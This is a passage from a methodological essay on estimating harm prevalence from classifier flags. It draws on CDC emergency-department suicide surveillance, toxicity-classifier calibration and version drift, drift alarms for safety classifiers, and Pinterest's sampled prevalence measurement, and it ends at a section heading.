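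Real counts also differ between weekdays and weekends, so *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record* keeps separate baselines for the two. It treats false alarms on up to 10% of days, or 36 a year, as acceptable in practice. That many false alarms are tolerable only if each takes little effort to check.

If a definition wrongly catches about the same number of visits every day, those visits become part of the baseline and do not by themselves cause an alarm, but they do add noise. Random counts that average 20 a day have a standard deviation of about 4.5, so an alarm set at three standard deviations above the average takes roughly 13 extra visits to trigger. If the definition also caught 20 unrelated visits a day, it would take about 19.

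### The CDC's criteria

German and colleagues list nine attributes for evaluating a surveillance system: simplicity, flexibility, data quality, acceptability, sensitivity, predictive value, representativeness, timeliness and stability. Data quality and stability were not on the CDC's earlier list. The NSSP's great strength is timeliness, but it is weaker on representativeness and stability.

A surveillance system is representative if it accurately shows who falls ill, where and when. The hospitals in the program are not a random sample, and the CDC's page on respiratory illness shows no separate figures for Missouri because too few records there include a diagnosis. Many people with a given condition also never reach an emergency department. Singichetti and colleagues cite a survey estimate that 2.9 million people aged 12 or over attempted suicide in 2024, while their analysis found about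 166,000 emergency visits for suspected attempts that year. Even after scaling up for the hospitals left out, the visits would come to less than a tenth of the survey figure.

A surveillance system is stable if it keeps working and delivering data without interruption. Hospitals join the program, leave it or change how fully they report. According to Hartnett and colleagues, the program covered about 66% of US emergency visits in April 2019 and 73% a year later, so a raw count could have risen by about a tenth with no change in anyone's health. Singichetti and colleagues dealt with this by keeping only hospitals that had reported consistently for five years. These made up 59% of the facilities but supplied 81% of the visits.

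### Defining a suicide attempt

The program's first definition for suicide covered both suicidal thoughts and self-harm but could not distinguish between them. It searched complaints and diagnoses, allowed for common misspellings and left out patients who denied being suicidal. *Syndromic Surveillance of Suicidal Ideation and Self-Directed Violence* (Zwald, Holland and colleagues, 2020) used it to count 2.1 million visits in 2017 and 2018, or 1.3% of all emergency visits. The monthly rate rose 25.5% over the two years. The C2 rule would almost certainly have missed this rise, because an increase of 1.2% a month raises the baseline along with the count.

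In December 2019 the program added a definition meant only for acts. The NSSP Community of Practice's *CDC Suicide Attempt v1* (2019) describes its target as potentially injurious behaviour with any intent to die. Most of its codes, however, cover any deliberate self-harm, so a code for a self-inflicted cut does not show whether the patient wanted to die.

The code labelled "suicide attempt" captures few attempts, because the coding rules reserve it for those whose method is unknown. In *An emergency department medical record review for adolescent intentional self-harm injuries*, Hansen, Slavova and colleagues (2021) read the full records of 207 visits by children and adolescents to one Kentucky hospital, all coded as deliberate self-harm. They found a documented intent to die in 95 visits, but only seven of the 207 had entered the sample through the suicide-attempt code.

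State health departments complained that version 1 missed true attempts and counted non-suicidal self-harm. The CDC (2022) replaced it with a stricter version 2, under which a visit counts if the codes record an attempt, or both self-harm and suicidal thoughts. A visit without those codes still counts if the complaint contains a combination such as "tried" with "kill himself", unless the text also contains an excluded phrase such as "history of attempt" or "end of battery life", the latter presumably excluded because patients come in with failing pacemakers.

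When health departments tested a draft, it matched 41% fewer visits than version 1 in Ohio and 48% fewer in Rhode Island, in the same year of records. A chart that switched definitions partway would have shown a steep but false fall in suicide attempts. The CDC can avoid this because it keeps the original text and can run a new query over old visits. Singichetti and colleagues applied version 2, which dates from December 2022, to records from January 2021 onwards. An AI company could do the same with a new classifier, but only for conversations it has kept.

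*Self Harm v1* (Imm, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents the newest definition, which counts self-harm whether or not the patient meant to die. The paper calls the label on the 2019 definition inappropriate. In the new query's first tests outside Wisconsin, where it was written, 75% to 90% of the visits it found were valid. Some of the errors were people who had cut a finger while cooking or woodworking, because the query accepted "try" or "attempt" together with "cut". Removing that rule dropped 76 Wisconsin records, of which 72 were false positives and three were true cases. When the query was retested in three states, 88% to 97% of the visits it found were valid.

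Even a good definition must be updated as new codes come into use. In June 2026 the program added a code for deliberate poisoning with one class of antibiotics, a code that had been in use since October 2025.

### What chart reviews found

How accurate a definition looks depends on what it is meant to measure. *Multi-site medical record review for validation of intentional self-harm coding* (Gabella, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compared self-harm codes with medical records in three states. The first column of figures below gives the share of coded visits in which a physician had diagnosed deliberate self-harm. The second, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the share in which the self-harm was also suicidal.

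| | Self-harm | Suicidal self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland (one hospital) | 90% | 58% |
| Colorado | 92% | 71% |
| Massachusetts | 97% | 55% |

The same Massachusetts codes are nearly perfect as a measure of self-harm, but they are right only a little more than half the time as a measure of suicide attempts. The figures in the second column also differ between states, so no single correction would convert a count of self-harm into a count of suicide attempts.

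These reviews started from visits that the codes had flagged, so they cannot show what the codes missed. In *Assessing Detection of Children With Suicide-Related Emergencies*, Edgcomb, Tseng and colleagues (2023) had clinicians read the notes from 600 mental-health visits by children aged 10 to 17 in one Los Angeles hospital system. The clinicians found self-injurious thoughts or behaviour in 284. The CDC's list of codes had missed 29% of these, and the chief complaint had missed 54%. Sensitivity was 84% for girls and 69% for boys. At these rates, equal numbers of boys and girls in crisis would produce a count with about a fifth more girls than boys.

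The best figures for adults come from *Which Chart Elements Accurately Identify Emergency Department Visits for Suicidal Ideation* (2019), a review of 3,776 charts from eight departments. Complaints, physicians' diagnoses and codes together had a sensitivity of 85%, a specificity of 96% and a positive predictive value of 92%. These figures imply that about 35% of the charts were suicide-related, a far higher share than in an ordinary emergency department.

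The 96% specificity does not apply to all emergency visits. A definition with that specificity would wrongly flag about 4% of them, but the one Zwald and colleagues used flagged only 1.3%, including correct flags. Specificity must be much higher across all visits, probably because the record of a sprained ankle rarely contains anything that looks like suicide. Similarly, a safety classifier's specificity on a set of difficult conversations may not apply to all conversations.

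### Spring 2020

Because participation varies, the CDC usually reports a syndrome as a share of all emergency visits. This share is a reliable measure as long as other visits hold steady. In the four weeks from 29 March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, total visits were 42% lower than a year earlier. Hartnett and colleagues found that there were about 24,000 fewer visits a week for unexplained chest pain, but their share of all visits was 20% higher.

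The distortion was greatest among adolescents. Yard, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts Among Persons Aged 12–25 Years*, report the number and rate of suspected attempts, from which the other figures in this table follow:

| Ages 12–17, weekly average | Spring 2019 | Spring 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected suicide attempts | about 735 | 540 | −26% |
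| All emergency visits | about 63,000 | about 19,600 | −69% |
| Attempts per 100,000 visits | about 1,165 | 2,750 | +136% |

The last row alone suggests that attempts more than doubled, while the first suggests that they fell by a quarter. Neither row gives the true number of attempts. Yard and colleagues note that people with less serious injuries may have stayed away for fear of infection, which would make the count too low. They also suggest that parents at home all day may have noticed more and brought more children in.

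By early 2021 the evidence of an increase among girls was clearer, because both the count and the rate had risen. Weekly visits by girls were 51% above the 2019 level and the rate was 126% above it. For boys the rate was up 61% but the count only 4%, so most of the increase in the rate came from a drop in visits for other reasons.

*Mental Health–Related Emergency Department Visits Among Children Aged <18 Years* (Leeb, Bitsko and colleagues, 2020), a CDC report, found that these visits averaged 2,481 a week between mid-March and October 2020, down from 3,078 in the same period of 2019, while their share of all children's emergency visits rose 44%. The report cautions that the fall in other visits may have artificially inflated the share. Counts can mislead too. In the first eleven weeks of 2020, before visits fell, the number of mental-health visits was 38% higher than a year earlier, partly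 because more hospitals were reporting, while the share was only 11% higher.

Changes in the number of other visits continued to affect the share after the pandemic. Singichetti and colleagues report that the share of visits for suspected suicide attempts fell by 7% between 2021 and 2025. The monthly number of these visits barely changed, from 13,668 to 13,889, but the share fell because people made more visits for other reasons. The report also notes a small rise among adolescents from 2024 to 2025 and calls for timely monitoring. Their share rose by about 8%, but the count rose by only 2%, and a drop in adolescents' other visits accounts for the rest. The fall among adolescents since 2021 is better supported because both measures fell, the count by 13% and the share by 21%.

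A trigger rate has the same weakness. If an AI assistant gains millions of users who only want recipes, the share of conversations its classifier flags will fall even though no one is safer.

### Seasonal waves and new outbreaks

Emergency-department counts have done best at tracking illnesses that health officials already expect. Connecticut's system sorts complaints from 20 of the state's 32 emergency departments, and one urgent care clinic, into eight syndromes. The *Evaluation Of The Connecticut Hospital Emergency Department Syndromic Surveillance System* (2022) calls the system critical for tracking current stomach illness, particularly norovirus. Doctors in Connecticut do not have to report norovirus cases, so the state has no better source of data on it.

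The same counts were inversely correlated with stomach illness caused by bacteria, even after the evaluators adjusted for the season. The inverse correlation also held for a narrower syndrome of bloody diarrhoea, which they had hoped would pick out the severe cases. An official who took a rise in the syndrome as a sign of bacterial food poisoning would usually have been wrong.

Spotting a new outbreak first has proved harder. According to the Connecticut evaluation, earlier work had found that emergency-department data were not useful for detecting stomach outbreaks early. The evaluation cites New York City's own review, *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, by Balter, Weiss and colleagues. One reason may be that the C2 rule requires a dozen or more extra visits to raise an alarm. A bad restaurant meal that sends six people to three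 different hospitals will not meet that threshold, although a doctor who sees two of the patients may well suspect the cause.

Westchester County, New York, learned of several unusual events over nine months through telephone calls from emergency staff, according to *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks*, a systematic review. The review classes both Westchester's system and one in New South Wales, Australia, as complements to conventional surveillance rather than replacements for it.

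For suicide, the value of alarms is still unproven. The CDC offers version 2 for detecting outbreaks of suspected attempts, and Imm and colleagues list early outbreak detection as a primary use of their definition. But the validation results for both definitions concern single visits, so they do not show how many alarms would be real clusters or how many clusters would trigger no alarm.

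## What happens to a measured rate when the classifier or the language changes

The CDC can apply a new definition to old emergency visits because it controls the query and has kept the text. Researchers who study abuse on social media usually have only the text. For most of the past decade, many of them sent it to the Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores how "toxic" a comment is from 0 to 1. Jigsaw occasionally retrained the model, often without notice, and people's language also kept changing. Perspective's history therefore helps show how a trigger rate can change when harm has not.

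### A year of toxic comments

Wu and Resnick used Perspective to estimate the weekly share of toxic comments on news in 2022. They gathered comments from Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube on 15,564 news stories. For each story, they took the same number of comments from every platform so that a controversial story would carry equal weight on all three.

The human labels covered comments from only one earlier month, August 2021. Five crowdworkers judged each of about 1,150 comments per platform, and the majority judgment became the label. Wu and Resnick used these labels to fit a calibration curve for each platform, which converts a score into the share of comments with that score that are toxic. Perspective's scores were too high on all three platforms, where fewer than half of the comments that scored 0.5 were toxic. A comment with that score was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on Reddit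 or Twitter/X, so a single curve for all three would have underestimated toxicity on YouTube.

The 2022 data had scores but no labels. Inferring labels from the scores required assuming that one of two parts of the relationship between them, as measured in August 2021, still held.

One assumption is that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same over time. Toxic comments in 2022 would then have the same spread of scores as toxic comments in August 2021, and the same would hold for harmless comments. Only the proportion of toxic comments could change. For a classifier that either flags a comment or doesn't, this means that sensitivity and specificity stay constant, which the Rogan–Gladen correction also requires.

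The other assumption is that the calibration curve is stable, so that a comment scoring 0.8 in 2022 is as likely to be toxic as one that scored 0.8 in August 2021. For a yes-or-no flag, the equivalent assumption is that the positive predictive value and the share of true cases among unflagged items both stay constant.

Unless the classifier is perfect, both assumptions cannot hold while prevalence changes. The million-conversation example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that the trigger rate rises from 0.22% to 0.34% and nobody has labelled any of the new conversations:

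| | Earlier period | Later period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger rate | 0.22% | 0.34% | +55% |
| Prevalence if scores are stable within each class | 0.15% | 0.30% | +100% |
| Prevalence if the calibration curve is stable | 0.15% | 0.22% | +44% |

If sensitivity and specificity have not changed, only new cases can explain the extra flags, so prevalence has doubled, as in the earlier example of a trend. The estimated change in prevalence is then larger than the observed change in the flag rate. If instead the calibration curve has not changed, about 55% of the extra flags are true cases, as before, and the rest are harmless conversations that look dangerous. Prevalence has then risen by about 0.07 percentage points, which is less than the rise in the flag rate.

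The two methods also fail differently at the extremes. If a calibration curve runs only from 20% to 60%, every estimate based on it stays within that range, however much the traffic changes. The method that assumes stable scores within each class can instead push an estimate to 0% or 100%.

### Choosing an assumption

Wu and Resnick base the choice between assuming stable scores within each class and assuming a stable calibration curve on the direction of causation. In medicine, a disease usually causes its symptoms. If more people fall ill, there will be more patients with the same range of symptoms, so scores within each class should be fairly stable. In toxicity labeling, causation runs the other way, because readers see the words and then judge them. If the words change but readers' standards do not, a stable calibration curve is more plausible.

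For a suicide classifier, whether the condition or the text comes first depends on the ground truth. If the condition is that the user is at risk, it comes first and shapes what the user writes. If the condition is that a clinician reading the conversation would see signs of suicidal intent, the text comes first. A company could therefore need different assumptions for two figures it calculates from the same flags.

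Either assumption can fail even when its causal story is true. A classifier might give 0.5 both to song lyrics about suicide and to veiled remarks by people in danger. If the song becomes popular, the share of texts scored 0.5 that are true cases falls, even though the classifier and clinicians' judgment of any given text have not changed. The assumption that scores within each class are stable fails when people at risk start to express themselves differently. Suppose many begin to write "unalive" for "kill", the classifier does not recognize the word, and its sensitivity drops from 80% to 60%. The trigger rate in the example falls from 0.22% to 0.19%. Correcting this rate with the old sensitivity gives a prevalence of 0.11%, a false improvement of 25%.

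A more accurate classifier reduces the error caused by choosing a method whose assumption doesn't hold. Wu and Resnick simulated data in which they knew the truth, and applied each method both where its assumption held and where it did not. Prevalence started at 20% in the first two rows below, 23% in the third and 31% in the fourth.

| What was stable in the simulation | Classifier | True later prevalence | Estimate assuming stable scores within each class | Estimate assuming a stable curve |
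|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores within each class | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Scores within each class | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even the weak classifier gave good estimates when the assumption was right. Under the wrong assumption, the strong classifier's estimates were off by at most about seven points, while the weak classifier's estimate barely rose in one case when the true prevalence tripled and was close to 100% in the other. The confidence intervals gave little indication of these errors. For an estimate of 23.9%, where the true prevalence was 60%, the 95% interval ran from 22.6% to 25.7%, because it accounts only for sampling error and is calculated as if the assumption were correct.

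Wu and Resnick estimated that 12.93% of real YouTube comments from 2022 were toxic, compared with 9.39% on Twitter/X and 7.75% on Reddit. Towards the end of the year, their estimates ranked Twitter/X as less toxic than Reddit when they assumed that scores were stable within each class, but more toxic when they assumed that the calibration curve was stable. The choice of assumption affected the estimates far more than sampling error did.

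In May 2022, partway through the series, Perspective began to give many comments much lower scores. Wu and Resnick treated it as a new classifier from then on and fitted a second set of calibration curves to the August 2021 comments. Estimates that assumed stable scores within each class still dropped sharply at the changeover, as did the uncalibrated scores. Estimates that assumed a stable calibration curve moved only a little, up on Reddit and YouTube and down on Twitter/X. Since a sudden and lasting change in people's behaviour that month was unlikely, they count the smaller shift as evidence for assuming a stable curve.

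The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a method that dampens every change will produce a smooth series whether or not its assumption is true. Both sets of curves also came from the same labelled comments, which pulls the estimates on either side of the changeover towards the same starting level. Labels from 2022 would have tested the assumption directly, and Wu and Resnick recommend collecting a second calibration sample of this kind. As a cheaper check, they suggest running two independent classifiers and preferring the assumption under which the classifiers' estimates agree.

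### When the classifier is updated

Suppose a company updates the classifier in the million-conversation example, and specificity falls from 99.9% to 99.8% while harm and sensitivity stay the same.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Correct flags | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| False flags | about 1,000 | about 2,000 |
| Trigger rate | 0.22% | 0.32% |
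| Positive predictive value | 55% | 38% |
| Prevalence after correction with the old specificity | 0.15% | 0.275% |

The trigger rate rises by 45%. An analyst who corrects it with the old specificity enlarges the error and reports an 83% rise in prevalence. To get 0.15% again, the analyst needs the new specificity, which someone has to measure first. Outside observers would find it hard to tell the update from a real rise in prevalence, since a true doubling under the old classifier would have raised the trigger rate to a similar level, 0.34%.

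More accurate classifiers cause breaks in the measured rate too. If the update had instead raised specificity to 99.95%, the trigger rate would have fallen by 23% with no change in actual harm. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes a replacement that was more accurate than its predecessor, especially outside English, added categories of harm, and recalibrated the scores. Any of these changes could move a published rate. For example, an increase in self-harm flags among Korean speakers after the switch might mean only that the older model had missed cases the new one catches.

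Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how much Perspective's scoring had changed by resubmitting text it had already scored. Their main test used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. In the published scores, which dated from before September 2020, Perspective rated 21,744 of the sentence openings toxic. In February 2023, it rated 11,676 of the same openings toxic, a fall of 46% by these counts, though the paper gives 49%.

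The update shifted the distribution of scores by 0.19 for threat, 0.10 for toxicity and 0.05 for flirtation, on a scale from 0 to 1. A conversion factor for one category would therefore have been wrong for another.

Small shifts can also reorder a ranking. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, kept the Perspective scores each model received when it joined. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of all 37 models when the benchmark was about six months old. On its main toxicity measure, the values for 13 models changed, causing 24 changes of rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its share of toxic output fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. In another test, the toxicity figure for a recently published method of making models less toxic fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. The researchers found no announcement from Perspective that would explain the drop.

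Freezing a classifier would avoid such breaks, but its errors would still change as language does, and it would slowly become less sensitive to new expressions. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) criticise Jigsaw for retraining silently but accept that new slurs and coded language made retraining necessary. Figures from an updated classifier can't be compared with the old ones, so a company that wants a long series has to update the classifier and then measure the effect of each update.

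### Different classifiers on the same chats

Switching to another company's classifier can change a rate more than updating the existing one does. In *WildChat*, at least one of Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation service flagged 10.46% of user turns, well above the share that each flagged individually. The researchers looked at turns that only one tool had flagged and judged most of them toxic. If all the flagged turns were toxic, OpenAI's service caught at most 58% of toxic turns and Detoxify at most 78%, since both may have missed others.

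The overall rate also depends heavily on sexual content, which accounts for 88.5% of the user turns that OpenAI's service flagged. A small change in how the service treats erotica would outweigh any change in threats or self-harm.

Classifiers can disagree about which product is worse. Yan and colleagues report the share of each assistant's replies that two classifiers flagged as toxic:

| Assistant | Detoxify | OpenAI's service |
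|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| Grok | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| ChatGPT | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Perplexity | 0.5% | 1.8% |

Claude has the highest rate under Detoxify, but under OpenAI's service its rate is half of Grok's and below Gemini's. Claude's figures come from only 946 conversations. When the rate counts conversations with at least one flagged reply instead of individual replies, Claude ranks second under Detoxify and fourth under OpenAI's service. If a regulator ranked these products by trigger rate, the order would therefore depend on which classifier the regulator used and whether it counted replies or conversations.

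Yan and colleagues also conclude that their chats are less toxic than those in WildChat, because OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2.9% of user turns in their chats and 6.05% in WildChat. But they took the WildChat figure from its paper, which appeared in May 2024, and OpenAI replaced its moderation model that September. Unless both teams used the same model, the gap reflects differences between the classifiers as well as between the users. Rescoring a few thousand WildChat turns with the model they used on their own chats would have shown how much each contributed.

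A newer collection, *sharetrawl* (2026), extends the same corpus to 244,484 shared conversations. Detoxify flags 1.69% of the turns it scored there, and Llama Guard 3 flags 4.80%, nearly three times as many. The rates differ partly because Llama Guard covers several kinds of unsafe content, while Detoxify mainly detects rudeness and abuse. Rates also depend on the threshold. *sharetrawl* counts a turn as toxic when its Detoxify score is at least 0.5, whereas Yan and colleagues used 0.1, so their Detoxify rates are not comparable. No people checked the labels, so it is unclear which rate is closest to the truth.

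Two labelling methods can even produce opposite trends from the same data. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, examined 1.25 million news comments that crowdworkers had already labelled. By the human labels, the toxicity rate fell by 0.12 percentage points with each further level of replies. When the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the same comments, the rate rose by 0.93 points per level.

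The word "you" caused most of the false rise in Haiku's flag rate deeper in threads. Haiku wrongly flagged 12% of harmless comments that did not contain "you" or related forms, and 51% of those that contained four or more such words. A single human rater wrongly flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Deep replies address someone more often than opening comments do, so Haiku wrongly flagged them more often. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed about two-thirds of the false rise.

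Correcting for Haiku's average error rates made the result worse, giving a rise of 2.02 points per level. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by a number less than one, so it enlarges any slope, whether real or spurious. The correction works only if the error rates are the same at every depth.

Good agreement with human labels would not have exposed the problem either. Yue and Vance prove that a labeller could score 0.9 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, and still report anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. This bias did not show up in the chatbot dialogues they tested, but a safety classifier could have a similar one. For example, if a classifier makes more false flags in long conversations and a redesign encourages people to talk for longer, the trigger rate will rise even though the classifier's average accuracy on a fixed test set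 has not changed.

### Bridging samples

A bridging sample, in which the old and new classifiers score the same traffic, directly measures the effect of an update. In the example, the company would run both classifiers on the million conversations from the week of the changeover. The old one flags about 2,200 and the new one about 3,200. Since the conversations are identical, the update accounts for the entire difference.

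Scoring needs no human labels, so a company can run both classifiers on a whole week of traffic. A small sample would be of little use for rare conditions, because the two classifiers would differ by only about ten flags in 10,000 conversations.

The ratio of the two counts, 1.45, correctly converts earlier figures only if prevalence was the same as in the changeover week. If prevalence later doubled, the old classifier would flag 0.34% of conversations and the new one 0.44%, a ratio of 1.29. The gap would still be 0.10 percentage points, because the update added a nearly constant number of false flags. If the update had changed sensitivity instead, the gap would have grown with prevalence. The company could find out which error rate changed by having people label the conversations on which the two classifiers disagree. In the example, reviewers would label roughly 1,000 new flags and find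 that all of them are false.

Yue and Vance's results suggest doing this separately for different languages, conversation lengths and kinds of user, because an average over all traffic can hide errors in opposite directions.

Researchers can convert rates from one classifier to another only while both classifiers are available and someone has kept the text. Wu and Resnick could fit new curves in 2022 because they still had the August 2021 comments. Perspective will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and nobody will then be able to score new text with it. Jigsaw will not directly help users migrate. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 public datasets, so that researchers can run a successor on the same text and compare. The release contains identifiers and scores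 but not the text, and some of the original posts may disappear. Conversion factors based on these public datasets and benchmarks also may not suit private chats.

Pozzobon and colleagues propose a simpler version for benchmarks, in which researchers keep a fixed control set and rescore it whenever a new model joins the benchmark. If the control scores change, the classifier has changed, and earlier results need rescoring. Rescoring the control set cannot reveal changes in language, because its text never changes. If the control scores hold steady while the trigger rate moves, the traffic has changed, and only fresh labels can show whether harm has changed or just the way people write.

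A change in a measured rate can have more than one explanation, even when it coincides with a model update. In WildChat, the share of toxic chatbot replies fell sharply after June 2023, which the paper attributes mainly to OpenAI's update of its models on 27 June. But the researchers had suspended the GPT-4 version of their service to save money, and it had no traffic from July to October, so the mix of models changed at almost the same time.

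### Version labels

Readers need to know which classifier produced each figure. Pozzobon and colleagues ask operators of classifier services to number their versions and announce changes, and ask researchers to publish the date on which they scored their text. Hartmann and colleagues want the exact model, dataset and metric reported with every result. They also report that Jigsaw offered neither fixed versions nor a record of changes, and that it announced updates in an online group but said it could not announce all of them there.

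OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* lists its moderation model under a dated name, Omni-moderation-2024-09-26. Developers can also call the model through the alias "omni-moderation-latest", but Hartmann and colleagues warn that the model behind the alias may change. The sharetrawl project is gradually scoring its conversations through that alias. If OpenAI replaced the model partway through, one column of the dataset would contain scores from two classifiers.

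When the classifier is a general language model following written instructions, any record of its version has to include those instructions. Hartmann and colleagues note that researchers track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions.

### Drift alarms

Version labels and control sets deal with changes that a company makes itself. Users and their language also change, but no one records when, and the trigger rate may not reflect these changes. Suppose 1,000 more people in the million-conversation example become suicidal but use words the classifier never catches. True cases rise by two-thirds, from 1,500 to 2,500, but the classifier still flags about 2,200 conversations.

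Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested an alarm for this situation. They added small statistical models, called probes, that use a safety classifier's internal activity to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong. One probe handles "safe" verdicts and another handles "unsafe" ones, because missed harm can occur only among "safe" verdicts. The monitor counts verdicts with low estimated reliability and keeps a running total, called a CUSUM (cumulative sum), of the evidence that they have become more common than in normal traffic. The total can show a small but persistent increase that no single day's count would reveal.

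In the test, Llama Guard 3 processed a stream of recorded exchanges that included a category of harm the probes had not been trained on. The new category rose steadily from zero to 30% of traffic over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, which covered ten categories. At the median first alarm, the new category made up 11.5% of traffic, so about 400 such items had already arrived. On clean traffic, the monitor raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs.

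A much simpler monitor, which compares the distribution of the classifier's recent scores with that of normal traffic, did about as well without access to internal activity. It also detected all 100 campaigns, at a median of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms in the 90 clean runs. The simple monitor seems the better choice for a company that only wants to know when to look more closely. Another established method was useless at the same setting because it raised an alarm on every clean run.

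When an alarm goes off in this system, people label a fresh batch of traffic, and the company uses the labels to retrain the probes. In 79 of 100 episodes, the retrained system met the required standard within the limit of 1,500 labels, using a median of 600. But the standard allowed performance to fall by up to five percentage points, and the share of harmful items caught improved in only 44 of the 79. The other 21 episodes would have required retraining the classifier itself.

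The experiment's conditions were far from those of a live assistant. Sandoval and Topcu simulated the drift, used only one classifier in these tests, studied single exchanges in English, and took their ground truth from another language model, GPT-5-Nano. The probes also need access to the classifier's internals, which outside auditors rarely have. Most importantly, a shift to 11.5% of traffic is far larger than a condition that affects 0.15% of conversations. A company with millions of conversations a day could detect smaller shifts than a test with 19,000 items, but nobody has yet shown how small.

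Repeated drift was harder to catch. In five more trials, Sandoval and Topcu introduced one new category after another and, after each successful repair, reset the monitor to treat the current mixture as normal. Two trials ended with a category that set off no alarm, in one case after attack material had grown to more than half of the reference traffic. The C2 rule has the same weakness when counts rise slowly. Because only an alarm triggers labelling, nobody collected the labels that would have shown how much harm the classifier was missing.

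## How social-media companies measure prevalence by sampling

Large social-media companies regularly label fresh samples of what users saw, including content that no classifier flagged and nobody reported. They use these samples to estimate prevalence, which on social media means the share of all views that went to content breaking a given rule.

### Why the companies count views

Facebook (2019) compared its method to air-quality testing, in which regulators measure the concentration of a pollutant in sampled air. Facebook samples views, so a post viewed a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post viewed once. The sample covers harmful content that the company found too late, was slow to review, wrongly left up or never noticed.

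A count of removals covers only what the company found. Facebook also publishes a "proactive rate", the share of removed content that its systems found before any user reported it. For hate speech this rate rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but it leaves out whatever Facebook missed, as Rosen (2021) concedes in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. If software finds 97 of the 100 posts that a company removes, the proactive rate is 97% whether the company missed ten other posts or ten thousand. Rosen preferred to measure the prevalence of hate speech, which stood at 0.05% of views. Rosen was a Facebook vice-president defending the company against press reports based on leaked documents, but the argument holds regardless of that motive.

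User reports also miss some harmful content, because people who seek it out have little reason to report it. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that prevalence at Pinterest, an image-sharing site, correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* reports a rate of 16 to 18 views in every 10,000 for the last quarter of 2020. Weighting by views would matter less for AI assistants, because a conversation usually has only one reader. But a company would have the same reason to sample conversations its classifier did not flag.

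### How Pinterest samples and reweights

Pinterest has measured prevalence daily for over a year, although it keeps the actual levels confidential. In typical set-ups it labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts ("Pins") a day for each policy. Because violations are rare, it gives Pins with a high risk score from its safety models a better chance of entering the sample:

sampling weight = views × (risk score + a small constant)

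The constant keeps even a Pin with a score near zero in the running.

Suppose that Pins scoring 0.9 receive 1% of all views and Pins scoring 0.1 receive the other 99%. Ignoring the constant, a sample of 1,200 would contain about 100 high-scoring Pins, where plain sampling by views would give 12. To undo this imbalance, the estimate counts each sampled Pin in inverse proportion to its score:

| Risk score | Pins sampled | Violations found | Weight of each Pin | Weighted Pins | Weighted violations |
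|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 36 | 1.11 | 111 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 1,100 | 2 | 10 | 11,000 | 20 |
| Total | 1,200 | 38 | | 11,111 | 60 |

The estimated prevalence is 60/11,111, or 0.54%, although 3.2% of the sampled Pins were violations. The two low-scoring violations account for a third of the estimate, and one more would raise it to 0.63%.

The risk score affects which Pins get a label but not whether they count as violations, so an outdated score distorts the prevalence estimate much less than it would distort a trigger rate. When Dobi and colleagues made the score progressively worse in a simulation, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true prevalence, but the 95% interval widened by 27% and then by 63%.

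Using the score narrowed that interval by 46% compared with sampling by views alone, about the same improvement as labeling 3.4 times as many items. But relying too heavily on the score can widen the interval. When the researchers raised the score to the fourth power, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times wider than with the plain score, because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated each estimate.

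Pinterest reports its estimates internally with 95% confidence intervals and compares weekly averages to follow trends. In the three policy areas that Dobi and colleagues describe, it can reliably detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5%. They add that labelling decisions and shifts in topic often cause more of the daily variation than sampling error does, and a larger sample would reduce only the sampling error.

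### Checking the language model's labels

Pinterest labels Pins with a language model, which takes each Pin and the written policy as input and outputs a label with a short reason. This costs about 95% less per label than human review. Before launching a metric, the company compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, people relabel a random part of the daily sample.

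In one policy area, Dobi and colleagues compared several models with a single trained reviewer, using experts' labels as ground truth. The models' sensitivity ranged from 14 percentage points below the reviewer's to 4 points above. An unannounced model update could therefore shift measured prevalence even if true prevalence stayed the same.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure, but applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the labeller's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. If the measured prevalence were 0.15%, that threshold would be 0.015%. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate was below the threshold, reviewers would have to check about 20,000 harmless items and find no false positives.

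The company is also suspicious of sudden rises in measured prevalence, because errors in labelling a rare violation usually push the figure up. It reruns the labelling and sends the positives that most affect the figure to experts. This is sensible, but a company that checked only rises would correct mainly the errors that inflate its figures, and the figures would end up too low.

### What outside assessors examined

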